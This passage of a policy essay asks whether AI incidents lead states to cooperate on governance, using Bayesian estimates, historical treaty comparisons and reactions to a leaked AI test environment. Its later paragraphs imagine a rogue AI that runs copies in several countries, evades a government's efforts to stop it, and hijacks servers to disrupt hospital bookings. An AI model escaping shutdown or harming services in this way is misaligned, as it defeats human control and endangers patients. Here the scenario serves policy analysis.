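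Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks the argument is 50 percent likely to be right. The chance of a joint mechanism within five months of incidents like these might be 10 percent if the argument is right and 5 percent if it is wrong. Seeing no mechanism should then lower the observer's belief only to about 49 percent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95)). After an episode that one government had visibly failed to end, the chance of a mechanism within a year might be 60 percent if the argument is right and 10 percent if it is wrong. Starting again from 50 percent, the observer's belief should then fall to about 31 percent if no mechanism appeared and rise to about 86 percent if one did.

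Four and a half months is also a short time. States agreed treaties five months after Chernobyl, but they had an established agency in Vienna to work through, and the health regulations took about two years after SARS. The incidents also don't explain all of the diplomacy since. At the G7 summit in France, before the July break-in, President Macron urged democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*.

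The content of the declarations gives some support to a modest form of the argument. In July a company's test environment leaked, and the company noticed late. In September and November governments responded to those failures by asking for stricter testing and quicker reporting. If that pattern holds, an episode that exposed a failure of cooperation between states might lead them to address it. The British response is evidence against the argument, since ministers recognized the limits of acting alone and used them as a reason to do less at home. Their later interest in the G20 makes this evidence less clear than it was in September.

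A real test of whether the need for joint action produces pressure for it would require copies of a rogue AI running in several countries and at least one capable government that did everything it could to stop the AI. The AI would then have to return from a country that had not acted, soon enough for the public to connect its return with that country's inaction.

One company's logs would not be enough evidence. Security teams in several countries would also need to find the same model on their own machines and see it return. The response would depend, too, on why the host country had not stopped the AI. If the cause was a cloud company that ignored emails over a weekend, that would be a good argument for setting up contact points and agreeing on consent in advance. Neighbors of a country that protected the AI on purpose might instead cut their links to it and arm themselves.

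A cheap, unsophisticated agent could cause such an episode by hijacking rented servers and disrupting hospital bookings in a dozen countries, even if its maker were a criminal who had lost control of it. Governments would probably also need to recover within weeks, while the memory was fresh and there was still time to act. The argument would pass a serious test if they then agreed on who may order what in another country, and fail it if they built separate national networks and blamed one another.
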